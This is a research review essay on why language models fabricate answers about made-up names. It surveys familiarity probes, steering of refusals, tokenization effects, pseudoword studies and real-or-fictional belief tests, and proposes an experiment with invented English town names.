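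Equal token counts don't make the names look equally natural. To check for this, Brzezinka trained simple classifiers on the spelling of the names, without a language model. The best classifier used short letter sequences and reached an AUROC of 0.79, while probes on the internal states of four language models reached 0.86 to 0.93. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the best spelling classifier achieved between two-thirds and four-fifths of the probes' separation.

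Brzezinka concludes that the probes use more than the surface form of a name. This seems right, but the probes may also rely heavily on that form. An invented name could therefore score high because it contains common Polish letter sequences rather than because it resembles names the model has learned.

### A signal that varies by degree

The same study covers twelve models from four families. Bielik and PLLuM are adapted to Polish, while Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are multilingual models with no special focus on Polish. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate real entities in the three most popular bands from invented ones, then correlated the probe's scores for all the real entities with their page views.

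| Family | Models | Correlation with popularity | Real and invented names, largest model (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.93 |
| PLLuM | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | 0.00 to 0.11 | 0.86 |

In the Polish-adapted models, the signal tends to be stronger for more popular entities. Two of the PLLuM models can be compared with the existing models that their developers trained further on Polish text to make them. The correlation between signal strength and popularity rose from 0.19 to 0.36 in the one based on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the one based on Mistral NeMo 12B. The size and architecture stayed the same, so the additional Polish text is the likely cause.

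Training the probes on popular entities may have made their scores somewhat sensitive to popularity. But Brzezinka trained the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 probes the same way, and their scores hardly tracked popularity. The largest Bielik model's accuracy also rose with popularity, from 6% in the least popular band to 68% in the most popular.

Probes on Gemma-4 and Qwen3 separated real names from invented ones fairly well, but their scores were nearly the same for famous and obscure entities. The largest Qwen3 model gave mostly correct answers about only seven of 240 real entities. Since it knew little about most of them, its probe may have detected that the invented names looked slightly wrong. The apparent familiarity signal in these models could therefore be partly a measure of how well formed a name is, which would fit the ordinary-name view better.

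Brzezinka also tested whether the signal depended on the language of the question. In six models, probes trained on Polish questions kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC when the question was in English and the Polish name stayed the same. On names that weren't in the training data, the probes kept 98% to 100% in Bielik but only 74% to 93% in Gemma-4. The signal therefore comes mostly from the name. The large effects of asking for a headquarters instead of a chief executive probably don't come from this signal, although Brzezinka changed only the language of the question and not what it asked.

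A graded familiarity signal makes the resemblance hypothesis possible, because a name similar to a known one could produce a weaker version of the known name's signal. But the signal's correlation with popularity reflects how often a model has encountered an exact name, and doesn't show that familiarity spreads to similarly spelled names.

### Steering Gemma-4-12B

Ferrando and colleagues had already used steering to change whether Gemma 2 refused. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* reports a similar experiment on Gemma-4-12B. Of the models whose behaviour Brzezinka tested, only this one regularly refused. The experiment used the 126 athletes from the Bielik study. Brzezinka averaged the model's internal states for the famous athletes, subtracted the average for the obscure and invented ones, and added multiples of the difference to the model's internal state at layer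 30 of 48 while it answered.

| Athletes | Refused without steering | Refused when pushed towards "familiar" | Refused when pushed towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

The refusal rate for the obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Pushes of the same size in random directions never caused a refusal and mostly produced garbled text, so the result depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the model.

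The pushes were also much smaller than the ones Che and Li criticised in the Gemma 2 experiment. Each push towards "familiar" was about 13% as long as the internal state, and each push towards "unfamiliar" was about 39% as long. But Brzezinka applied the push at every token, so the total disturbance may still have been far outside the normal range. Brzezinka also tested the steering on the same athletes used to calculate the direction. A direction calculated from only some of the athletes separated the rest almost equally well, but Brzezinka didn't repeat the steering on those left out.

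Without steering, the model refused questions about invented athletes less often than questions about obscure real ones. We would expect the opposite if the model detected whether a person exists. The invented names might have looked more typical, or the obscure athletes might have had unusual names. With 42 athletes in each group, the difference of seven refusals could also be due to chance.

### Which unfamiliar names the model refuses

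Steering shows that changing the signal can cause or prevent a refusal. For the familiarity view to be right, the signal's normal variation must also affect whether the model refuses. When Gemma-4-12B answers questions about some invented athletes and refuses others, the athletes it answers about should be the ones that seem more familiar to it.

Brzezinka tested this with the measure of spread from the middle layers. Among the famous athletes, the measure was almost always lower for those the model refused to describe (AUROC 0.96), as the familiarity view predicts, though there were only seven such refusals. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the AUROC was only about 0.6, and the intervals included 0.5, so the result could be due to chance. Probes on layers near the end of the model predicted the refusals in this second group with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98.

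This result weakens the familiarity view on the point that matters most for made-up names. The model answered questions about roughly a third of the invented athletes, and if it had falsely recognized them, their names should have stood out in the middle layers. However, the test was too small to rule out false recognition. With 27 refusals and 15 answers, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.6 is about 0.4 to 0.8, using a standard approximation. The measure of spread is also cruder than the direction used for steering and may have missed differences that affected the model.

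The late layers don't provide an alternative explanation by themselves. Brzezinka read them at the last token before the answer, where the model may already be preparing to refuse, so their success could mean that a decision is visible shortly before it appears in the text, whatever caused it. Brzezinka also calculated a separate refusal direction at layer 44. Subtracting it lowered refusals about invented athletes from 64% to 31%, but adding it had little effect, even on the famous athletes. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction (cosine −0.14), so the two aren't simply the same signal at different depths.

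These results may be compatible if only large differences in familiarity affect refusal. The difference between Lewandowski and an invented athlete is large enough, but the differences among invented athletes may be too small. Resemblance would then increase fabrication only if it brought an invented name much closer in familiarity to a famous one. A slight resemblance to many ordinary names might raise the familiarity signal without changing the answer.

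Whether a model acts on unfamiliarity depends heavily on its training. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers about real and invented entities and never refused, although probes could separate the real entities from the invented ones. In the Bielik study, the four models refused twice in 2,520 answers about athletes. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B received the same request and refused in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes.

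Even Gemma-4-12B treated unfamiliar names differently depending on what they referred to. It refused in 52% to 64% of its answers about real athletes, writers and musicians, but in only 3% of those about real cities, although the Bielik study found that the signal in Gemma-4 separated famous from invented cities very clearly. The most likely explanation is that Google trained the model to be cautious about biographies. A made-up town could therefore lead to more fabrication than a made-up writer, even if the two names seemed equally unfamiliar.

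### What a made-up name evokes

A model's internal states could help show whether it is drawing on facts about a similar real entity or guessing what is typical. A language model's last step is to compare its final internal state with a stored direction for each token it could produce. Researchers can apply the same comparison to an earlier state to see which tokens it would make most likely, a method called the logit lens.

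The results are often uninformative, because states for very different prompts favour the same common words. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, therefore subtracted the state for one prompt from the state for a closely matched one before applying this step:

difference in word scores = (h₁ − h₂) × W

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two internal states, and W contains the directions for all the tokens. Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out. The highest scores belong to words that the first prompt promotes more than the second, and the reverse is true of the lowest.

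Tuomi used this on Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, with sentences about real and invented people. The model continued "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" with "Tesla coil", and credited the invented Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, with the "first practical electric motor". Both answers were specific, but the model's internal states for Tesla yielded words including "alternating" and "electric", while those for von Vogelkirche yielded only pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von". Similarly, Marie Curie's name yielded "radio" and "radioactive", while the invented Helena Brandström's yielded "Brand", although the model credited her with discovering a new species of moth.

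Von Vogelkirche's name is seven tokens longer than Tesla's, which could affect the comparison. Tuomi repeated the comparison with an invented person, Halvard Kessler, whose name had the same number of tokens as the real names. The names Tesla, Curie and Newton still brought up words related to the scientists' work, while Kessler's brought up fragments of the name and unrelated words.

The result for mountains was similar. Phi-2 gave the invented Mount Silverhorn a height of about 2,800 metres, with almost as much confidence as it had in the height of the real Mount Cook. But Mount Cook brought up "volcano" and "climbers", while Silverhorn brought up only numbers such as 1100 and 1200. The model seems to have guessed a typical height for a mountain without retrieving anything about a particular one.

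These fabrications don't seem to come from mistaken identity. If the model had confused von Vogelkirche with a known inventor, some fact about that inventor should have appeared. But Tuomi didn't choose the invented names to resemble famous ones, so we can't tell from this comparison what a closer name would do. A name one letter away from Tesla might well bring up "alternating" too. The examples are also hand-picked from several hundred readings, most of them on one small model. As Tuomi notes, a fact can be present in an internal state and still be too weak to reach the top of the list.

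### Recalling a fact and guessing one

Earlier research showed that a model's internal states contain information about what it knows. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) classed a question as known if all of a model's sampled answers were right and unknown if all were wrong. Probes could predict the class from the model's internal states, and their accuracy rose quickly between the early and middle layers. It was less clear whether such probes detect truth or only the process of remembering.

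Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided wrong answers into two kinds in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts about real subjects. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

A large change meant the model had relied on something it associated with the name. For example, a model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because his name and the city often appear together. A small change meant the name had contributed little, as when a model with no information about Brenda Johnston gives Portland as her birthplace. The researchers set the cutoff at the average change for correct answers, so some answers they classed as unassociated may still have depended on the name, though less strongly.

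| Llama 3 8B | Wrong answers based on an association | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for separating them from correct answers (last-token probe) | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Share refused after training to refuse that kind | 33% | 82% |

Wrong answers based on an association look much like correct ones inside the model, because in both cases it is retrieving something linked to the name. This makes it harder to detect them or to train the model to refuse instead. Such answers were also more common for popular subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular third of subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular third.

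The study used only real subjects, but it suggests a distinction between made-up names that a model associates with a real person and those it doesn't. If a made-up name closely resembles a real one and makes the model retrieve facts about the real person, the fabricated answer should resemble ordinary recall internally, and a probe may miss it. An invented name with no such association should be easier to detect. A probe that works well on random invented names could therefore perform much worse on names chosen to resemble famous ones. Blocking information from the name would help show whether a fabricated detail came from an association with the name or from the rest of the question.

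### Detecting names that models write

Some detectors check names that a model produces in its own answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had several models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude then searched the web and labelled each of these as supported or not. The researchers trained probes to predict the labels from the model's internal state at each token, and scored each name by its highest-scoring token.

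For Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. The better probe found 72% of the unsupported items while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. Labelling errors limit the precision of these results. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia text, their labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

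Detectors trained on one model also worked on text from others, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A model's internal signals can therefore be used to detect a doubtful name in text that another model wrote. Those signals might respond to the unfamiliar name or to something that looks wrong in the surrounding text. Obeso and colleagues don't report whether their detectors are more likely to miss invented names that closely resemble real ones.

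*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested probes on the author names that models gave for academic papers. Probes that read the model's internal state at the last token of each name separated correct authors from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 in Qwen3 32B and 0.82 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The study calls the effect modest, partly because average precision, which measures how many of the flagged names are wrong, was only 2% above its baseline. But more than 97% of the names were wrong, so even a perfect detector would have improved on the baseline by less than 3%.

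Neither study directly tests the resemblance hypothesis. A wrong author can be a real researcher who didn't write the paper, and an unsupported date isn't a nonexistent entity. The models also wrote the names themselves, as they did with invented package names, instead of responding to names from a user.

### The nearest tests of resemblance

Two further studies varied made-up names in ways more relevant to the question. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared names from well-known fiction with newly invented ones. Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, doesn't exist, but a language model has probably read about it many times, so a strong familiarity signal for such a name wouldn't be a mistake.

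The researchers generated invented names such as "Eustapor" with letter pairs about as common as those in the fictional names, which controls for appearance better than matching token counts. They then gave 21 models statements about either invented or fictional names, presented as true, and counted how many real facts the models stopped accepting. They also ran an equivalent test with probes. Statements about invented names generally disrupted the models more, often making them reject over half of the facts they had accepted. But the study measures how stable a model's judgements are, not whether it fabricates. A famous fictional name is also itself familiar, whereas the resemblance hypothesis concerns names that seem familiar because they resemble others.

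*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) comes closest to varying resemblance while looking inside a model. It trained a model on invented facts that paired made-up places with real countries. Some of the place names combined tokens from real ones, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model lost more or less of its older knowledge depending on how much its internal states for the made-up names overlapped with those for real ones. Changing the country labels made little difference. Name similarity can therefore affect a model internally, but the effect here was forgetting after extra training, not fabrication in response to a question. Random codes also differ from place names in their general form, not only in how closely they resemble real names.

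No study found so far varies how closely made-up names resemble known ones, measures the familiarity signal and records whether the model fabricates. Ferrando and colleagues show the signal for a few altered names, such as "Michael Joordan", but do not test whether the model fabricates about them. Brzezinka's dataset of 240 invented names is public, so researchers could count how many real Polish names each one resembles and compare those counts with the probe scores. This partial test would show whether look-alikes score as more familiar. It would reveal less about fabrication, because only one of the four models asked about these names ever refused to answer.

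## Do language models judge pseudowords as people do?

People take longer to reject a pseudoword that has more neighbours, a result Heitmeier and colleagues also found in the British Lexicon Project. The resemblance hypothesis assumes that something similar happens in language models. But models receive text as tokens, which don't directly show their letters, so they may respond to different kinds of resemblance than people do. If so, the human findings are a poor guide to which made-up names will mislead a model.

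### How tokens change what a neighbour is

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives an example from a real tokenizer. That study's tokenizer encodes "young" as one token but splits the typo "youneg" into "you" and "neg". GPT-4o's tokenizer, according to Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, splits "glitter" into "gl" and "itter", but "glisten" into "g" and "listen". Letters and tokens therefore give different answers about which words are close:

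| Pair | Letter edits | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| youneg, young | 1 | none |
| youneg, you | 3 | you |
| glisten, glitter | 2 | none |
| glisten, listen | 1 | listen |

(In the middle of a sentence, "listen" usually has a separate token that includes the space before it, so even the last match depends on position.)

The same applies to names. A made-up name can differ from a famous one by a single letter and share none of its tokens, or look quite different and share a whole token. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers tend to be more vulnerable to typos when they keep whole words intact, because one changed character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Famous names are more likely than obscure ones to have their own token, so misspelling a famous name probably changes the model's input more.

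Shared tokens also affect how similar models judge two words to be. Chen and colleagues describe research by David Haslett in which models overestimated the similarity of the Chinese characters for "camel" and "tailbone", which share their first token but no meaningful part. The models also wrongly judged the French verb "entrons" to be unlike "portons" and "sortons", because the tokenizer had merged the shared ending "-ons" into the token "rons".

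However, models do encode a good deal of information about spelling. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), Llama 3 8B spelled out 94% of single tokens without an error, while an older model, Amber 6.7B, spelled out 59%. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) found that part of this information comes from the way words are spelled. When a tokenizer cut words into three-letter pieces, a probe identified letters with 80% accuracy in pieces from inside a word but only at chance (50%) in pieces from the start of one. A piece inside a word has to fit the letters before it, so its position gives the model some information about its spelling.

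### Rebuilding words from their pieces

A model may also undo the effects of tokenization by combining tokens into a whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, propose that models have an inner lexicon, a store of known words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 7B receives as two to four tokens, then made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among the words. Each token kept its usual position within a word, so "ing" still came at the end.

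A simple classifier labelled each string by comparing the model's internal state for that string with the four most similar states in a labelled set. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers but reached 89% at layer 13. With the state at the second-to-last token instead, accuracy reached only 61%. The model therefore seems to distinguish words from nonwords mainly once it has the complete string.

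The classifier's mistakes partly match the human pattern. The nonwords it classified as words typically resembled real ones, such as "quadruropic" and "nonwith", and the real words it rejected were often rare, such as "Unitarianism". But Kaplan and colleagues didn't count neighbours or test whether the error rate rose with resemblance. They attribute the false alarms to shared pieces of words, which isn't the same as closeness in spelling.

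A further test suggests that what makes a nonword hard for people to reject may not make it hard for a model. The researchers repeated the experiment with nonwords from the ARC Nonword Database, which psychologists designed to look like plausible English words. The classifier separated these from real words more easily than it did the shuffled tokens. Shuffled strings such as "nonwith" look odd to a reader but consist of pieces that are common in the model's training data.

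Kaplan and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B on typos. They took common words that are normally a single token and swapped two adjacent letters, deleted one or inserted one. At the best layer, the model's internal state matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases, compared with over 80% when they split the words into several tokens without misspelling them.

Recovering the word also helps the model find facts. When the researchers split country names into two tokens and asked for the capitals, the model answered 88% correctly. Removing the updates that rebuilt the country's name reduced this to 41%, while removing the same number of random updates reduced it only to 74%. If the model repairs a misspelled name in this way, it could therefore retrieve facts about the real entity.

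In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models questions split into single characters. The original tokens reappeared in the models' internal states, and removing them from the early layers substantially lowered accuracy. Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of the tokens and lost only 4 to 8 percentage points of accuracy compared with normal input, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36 points. But Qwen2.5 7B recovered just over half of the tokens and lost only 2 to 9 points, so recovery by this measure doesn't fully explain how much accuracy a model loses.

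Models also seem to favour stored words when they write. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) gave four models a definition and the first piece of a word. They completed the intended real word for 20% to 73% of items, depending on the model and language, but almost never completed an invented word (at most one of 399). The failure on invented words is unsurprising, since nothing in the prompt determined how they ended. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that models search for known words, which would make them more likely to substitute a known name than to accept a new one.

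### Choosing meanings for Italian pseudowords

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between models and people. They used two experiments from 2024 in which Italian speakers judged what pseudowords might mean. Each had 50 trials and a separate group of 60 people:

- In the first, people saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two pseudowords, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning.
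- In the second, they saw a pseudoword, such as "troganerio", and chose between two real words, "plotone" (platoon) and "assessore" (councillor).

The comparison model was fastText, an embedding method also used in PHANTOMBENCH. It represents a string by adding up vectors for its overlapping letter sequences. In each trial, one option was much more similar to the target than the other, as measured by fastText. The two options were matched in length and in edit distance from the target, so people couldn't just pick the one spelled more like it.

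Chen and colleagues gave the same choices to five language models, three times each, and took the majority answer. They then calculated how often that answer matched an individual person's choice. One version of the prompt only described the task, and the other also told the model to answer as a native Italian speaker aged 19 to 34.

| Agreement with people | Pseudoword options, plain prompt | Pseudoword options, persona | Real-word options, plain prompt | Real-word options, persona |
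|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.2% | 53.8% | 56.4% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.3% | 52.2% | 58.9% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 52.8% | 55.5% | 58.3% |
| o4-mini | 56.1% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 58.5% |
| Minerva-7B | 58.8% | 54.8% | 50.7% | 44.3% |

fastText agreed with people on 66.3% of trials in the first experiment and 58.1% in the second. These figures are better than they look, because people often disagreed with one another. The average disagreement on an item was about that of a 71–29 split, so even a model that always gave the more popular answer would have matched only about 70% of individual choices.

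When both options were pseudowords, only Minerva, a model trained largely on Italian, did better than chance, and only with the plain prompt. One such result in ten tests is weak evidence, and it narrowly lost significance when the researchers used only items for which every model had given a valid answer. When the options were real words, five of the ten results were above chance, and the best slightly exceeded fastText's. The persona made no consistent difference.

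The models' agreement with people also didn't depend on the same cues as fastText's. fastText agreed with people more often when the two options differed more by its own measure. Only DeepSeek-R1 showed this pattern, and only in the second experiment. fastText has an advantage because it always picks the closer option by its own measure, and the items were built around that measure. A model that relied on other reasonable clues to meaning could appear insensitive to meaning in this test.

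Chen and colleagues then checked whether the two reasoning models reasoned at greater length on items that people found harder. Only one of eight comparisons with people's response times showed a reliable link (o4-mini in the first experiment, correlation 0.28). o4-mini also wrote more on items where people disagreed in the second experiment, but DeepSeek-R1 showed no link in either experiment. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a doubtful substitute for human response time, at least for this task.

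Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, a tokenizer gives the model only one way of dividing a pseudoword, which may hide useful letter patterns. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which preserves a real Italian diminutive ending, but splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is informative. Second, most of the models were trained mainly on English, so they may capture Italian word patterns less well. The study can't separate these explanations, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested.

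The experiments are also only indirectly relevant to made-up names. Participants chose a meaning and did not have to decide whether a string was a word. Because the options had matching edit distances, the results don't show whether a model is more likely to accept a string that has many look-alikes. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a better result for models, which guessed the meanings of invented words more accurately than people did. But GPT-4 invented those words to fit their meanings, so they may have contained clues that language models use particularly well.

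### Lexical decision by probability

Researchers can give a model a version of lexical decision by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to a real word than to a similar pseudoword. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, did this for 1,000 common words and 1,000 rare ones, using pairs such as "sending" and "monding". They put only a space before each string.

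The best model with ordinary tokens chose the real word in 87.8% of pairs with common words. Models that read single characters scored 97% to 99%, including one with fewer than half a million parameters. In a suitable sentence, the best ordinary model rose to about 98%. Ordinary models therefore rely more on context to distinguish words from pseudowords, which matters because questions about made-up names often provide a very natural context. (One of the paper's examples of a nonword, "moggie", is in fact an informal British word for a cat.)

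Those pairs don't show whether a model prefers real words because it knows them or because they have more typical patterns. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, separated the two. They measured how typical a string was by adding up how likely each sound was after the two before it:

typicality = sum of log p(sound | previous two sounds)

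In about half of their 4,129 pairs, the real word and the pseudoword were about equally typical. In the rest, which they call inverted pairs, the pseudoword was more typical. They trained eight small models on 10 million or 100 million words, some on ordinary spelling and some on speech sounds.

| Type of pair | Real word preferred, 10 million words | Real word preferred, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
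| Similar typicality, real word is one token | 93–99% | 98–99% |
| Similar typicality, real word is several tokens | 77–82% | 80–81% |
| Pseudoword is more typical | 48–51% | 40–50% |

On the inverted pairs, a typical form cancelled the advantage of being a real word. More training and a larger model didn't help, and the models trained on speech sounds fell below chance. These results support the earlier concern that name probability partly reflects how well formed a name is. They also fit the ordinary-name view better than the familiarity view, since Ku and Pierrehumbert varied how typical the patterns were, not the number of similar words.

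People also find wordlike pseudowords harder to reject, but they can usually accept a familiar word with an unusual spelling, such as "yacht". The models' failure may come partly from the test, because a probability reflects how likely a string is to appear, and a model could give "yacht" a low probability yet correctly call it a word when asked. *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) proposes testing models more directly, with the yes/no vocabulary tests that people take, which include nonwords.

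### Real or fictional?

The equivalent test for names asks whether an entity exists. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, needed such a test to find out whether further training damages a model's sense of what is real. They asked questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

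belief = p(real) / (p(real) + p(fictional))

The probabilities were adjusted for answer length and averaged over several wordings. Before any further training, Qwen3-14B assigned an average belief of 91% to real entities and 6% to made-up ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the averages were 92% and 21%. These models can therefore usually tell made-up names from real ones when they have to choose.

The figures for made-up names are probably too low, because the researchers wanted items that the original models handled well. They dropped four made-up names that Llama rated more likely real than not. Those names would have been the most useful for studying false recognition. The researchers also kept only seven of the 15 wordings they tried, and how well a model seems to recognise made-up names depends heavily on the wording. In Qwen, the best wordings separated real from made-up entities by over 90 percentage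 points, whereas "In truth, X is" didn't separate them at all.

Some invented names with ordinary words seemed more believable. Average belief in Nexus Research and its assistant PRISM-4 was 17% to 25% for Qwen and 39% to 56% for Llama, depending on the part of the study. "Nexus Research" sounds more like a normal company than "Orrenhaus Labs", which is also invented. But this group had only five entries, four of them versions of the same assistant, and one of the system prompts apparently concerned PRISM-4, which may have raised the scores.

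Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a similar test with better-matched names. They paired 24 invented entities with real ones of the same type, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine. Qwen3-8B's average belief in the invented names was only 0.8%, so no single name can have scored more than about 20%. That includes "Lophura brennae", a made-up bird species in the same real genus as its partner, Lophura nycthemera. A real genus was therefore not enough to make this model call the species real.

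Training can change these judgements even when the names stay the same. After Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents about invented things, its belief in unrelated made-up names rose from 6% to about 60%, while its belief in real entities hardly changed.

A model that answers this question correctly also won't necessarily abstain on others. In PHANTOMBENCH, for example, models often gave a meaning for terms whose existence they wouldn't confirm.

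### How well the human predictions transfer

The evidence supports some of the human predictions much better than others:

| Prediction from people | Evidence in models |
|---|---|
| More neighbours lead to more false acceptance | Untested. Kaplan and colleagues' classifier confused nonwords with similar words, but they didn't count neighbours. |
| Names with many neighbours take more effort to reject | Untested for neighbours. Chen and colleagues found little link between reasoning length and human difficulty. |
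| Very close misspellings are easier to catch or correct | Supported. Models often recover the intended word, and coding models handle misspelled package names relatively well. |
| Alterations of famous names are easier to catch than alterations of obscure ones | Untested, but plausible, since the inner lexicon seems to lack many rare words. |
| Anything that encourages a "yes" raises false acceptance of every name | Supported. Instructions, question wording and training all have large effects. |

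The two supported predictions provide little evidence for the resemblance hypothesis, because the other views can explain them too. The prediction about the number of neighbours matters most, but no study has tested it directly in a model.

*Modelling word learning and recognition using visually grounded speech* (2022) measured the effect of neighbours in a small model that learned from speech and pictures. Having more neighbours helped the model recognise real words, especially rare ones. The study didn't include pseudowords, so it can't show whether neighbours also lead to false recognition.

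Counting neighbours among names is easy. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) generated every string one edit away from a name and looked each one up in a list. It found thousands of human names that nearly match those of countries, companies or diseases, such as "Danmark" and "Versache". But for a language model, a count based only on letters would miss names that share tokens. "Nonwith" would have few neighbours by that count, yet the classifier took it for a word.

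## An experiment that would separate the three views

The proposed experiment would ask the same questions about many invented English towns. Their names would vary independently in how closely they resemble known names and in how ordinary they look. Nobody has run the experiment, so the names, rates and predictions are only illustrations.

Towns are a practical choice for this experiment. Checking whether a town exists is fairly easy because Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, publishes a list of place names. Most town names are short enough that similar names exist. Real towns also have many recorded facts, so researchers can check whether a detail the model invents about a nonexistent town is true of a real town with a similar name.

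### Four properties of a name

The experiment would vary four properties:

- the distance to the nearest town the model knows: one edit, middling (a normalised distance of about 0.3 to 0.5) or far
- the number of neighbours, meaning known towns that are equally close
- the fame of the nearest town, using Wikipedia page views
- well-formedness, as rated by people who know English place names

These properties can't vary completely independently. A name far from every known town has no real neighbours, so researchers can vary the number and fame of neighbours only among the closer names.

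Groups of well-formed names should match each other on token count and name probability, and so should groups of malformed names. Well-formed names can't match malformed ones on probability, though, because a malformed name is improbable almost by definition.

Existing sets of invented names are unlikely to contain the right mixture. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark that replaces real names in documents with fictitious ones, uses a name generator instructed to avoid small edits of famous names and real roots with a slight suffix added. This helps keep a model's knowledge of real entities out of the test, but it also excludes the invented names that most resemble real ones.

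### Eight example names

The table scores eight invented names against a list of eight real places: Brighton, Saxmundham, Nelson, Newton, Melton, Felton, Belton and Welton. Brighton is famous, while Saxmundham is a small town in Suffolk.

| Invented name | Nearest place | Edits | Normalised | Places equally close | Well formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrighton | Brighton | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | yes |
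| Brightxn | Brighton | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | no |
| Waxmundham | Saxmundham | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | yes |
| Nelton | Nelson and five others | 1 | 0.17 | 6 | yes |
| Neltow | Nelson and five others | 2 | 0.33 | 6 | yes |
| Brightmere | Brighton | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | yes |
| Oskerby | none | 7 | 1.00 | none | yes |
| Ksoyrbe | none | 7 | 1.00 | none | no |

Wrighton and Brightxn are equally close to Brighton, so any difference between them should come from their appearance. Nelton and Neltow have the same six neighbours at different distances. Ksoyrbe is Oskerby with the letters scrambled.

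A real reference list would be much longer, which would change some of these scores. For example, Wrighton is also one letter away from Wighton, a small village in Norfolk. That resemblance matters only if the model has learned about Wighton, so researchers should first ask each model about real places and list only those it can describe correctly.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) shows why a complete registry can mislead. It measured the edit distance from each crate name that models invented to the nearest registered crate, and 41% of occurrences were only one or two edits away. For example, it paired the invented "myenum" with the real "tyenum". But a model could easily have formed "myenum" from "my" and "enum", a common programming term, without knowing that "tyenum" exists.

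To check that a town doesn't exist, researchers would look up its name and likely variant spellings in the Ordnance Survey list, then search the web and a large text corpus. Someone would have to read the results, because a name like Wrighton is also a surname and will turn up in a search even if no town has that name. Some of the eight examples may fail these checks, and researchers would replace those.

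### Questions and outcomes

Researchers would ask five questions about each name, using a new conversation for every question. Two assume that the town exists: "Which county is Wrighton in?" and "Who is the mayor of Wrighton?" Two others ask for the same facts without that assumption, as in "Is there an English town called Wrighton and, if so, which county is it in?" The fifth asks for a short description of the town, which gives the model more room to invent details.

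The county question has a few dozen possible answers, while a mayor could have almost any name. A plausible county should therefore be easier to produce than a plausible mayor's name. Researchers could confirm this by measuring the linearity of both relations on real towns.

Each response would fall into one of four groups:

| Outcome | Example response about Wrighton |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | "Wrighton is in Shropshire." |
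| Abstention | "I don't know of a town called Wrighton." |
| Open substitution | "Do you mean Brighton? That's in East Sussex." |
| Silent substitution | "Brighton is in East Sussex." |

The answer "Wrighton is in East Sussex" would count as fabrication because it presents Wrighton as a real town, even though the county may come from Brighton. A response that names a county but expresses doubt would also count as fabrication, with a separate label for the doubt.

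A pilot study should identify models that fabricate on some names and abstain on others. The prompts shouldn't invite the answer "I don't know", because inviting it nearly eliminated fabrication in Lu and colleagues' test.

### Testing for borrowed details

If a model describes Wrighton as a seaside resort in East Sussex with a royal palace, it is clearly drawing on Brighton. To measure this borrowing, researchers would list the details in each fabricated description, remove the town's name, and check whether each detail is true of the real town with the most similar name.

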